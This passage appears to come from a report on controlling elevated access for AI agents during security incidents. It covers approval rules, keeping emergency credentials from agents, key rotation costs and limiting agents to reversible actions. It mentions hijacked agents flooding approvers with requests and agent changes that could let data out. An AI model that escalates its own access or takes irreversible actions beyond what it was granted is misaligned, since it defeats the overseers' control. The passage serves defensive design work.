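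The company should also decide who may request elevated access. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) forbids even agents that have behaved well from starting a request that needs several approvers. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) keeps the credentials for emergency overrides away from agents, so only a person can use them. These rules stop a hijacked agent from flooding approvers with urgent requests, but a person then has to notice when an agent needs more access. In Portico, the agent can make the request itself, but only for access that somebody listed before the task began.

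**Planned rotation.** Brucker and Petritsch list cleanup after use as a standard step in a break-glass procedure. For credentials, that means replacing every key the agent read. Suppose this costs $2,000 in staff time, and a leak of login keys would then cost $50,000 instead of $1 million. Replacing the keys pays for itself if the chance of a leak is above about 0.2%. The company can save time by listing, before the emergency, which programs use each key.

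The company can let the agent make reversible changes without asking, such as isolating a laptop or blocking an outside address, provided it keeps the old settings and someone can restore them quickly. This gets much of the benefit of a fast agent without giving the agent access to any secret files. Isolating the wrong server might still stop customers' orders for an hour, so the company should exclude machines it cannot do without.

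Whoever grants elevated access also has to consider what each change makes possible. If the agent opens a firewall port at 13:00 and an administrator closes it at 13:10, the firewall is restored, but a copy of the customer table could have left through the port in the meantime. The agent should therefore be free to close connections but need approval to open them. The same applies to disabling and creating accounts, because a disabled account can be restored, but someone may use a new one to read files before it is removed.
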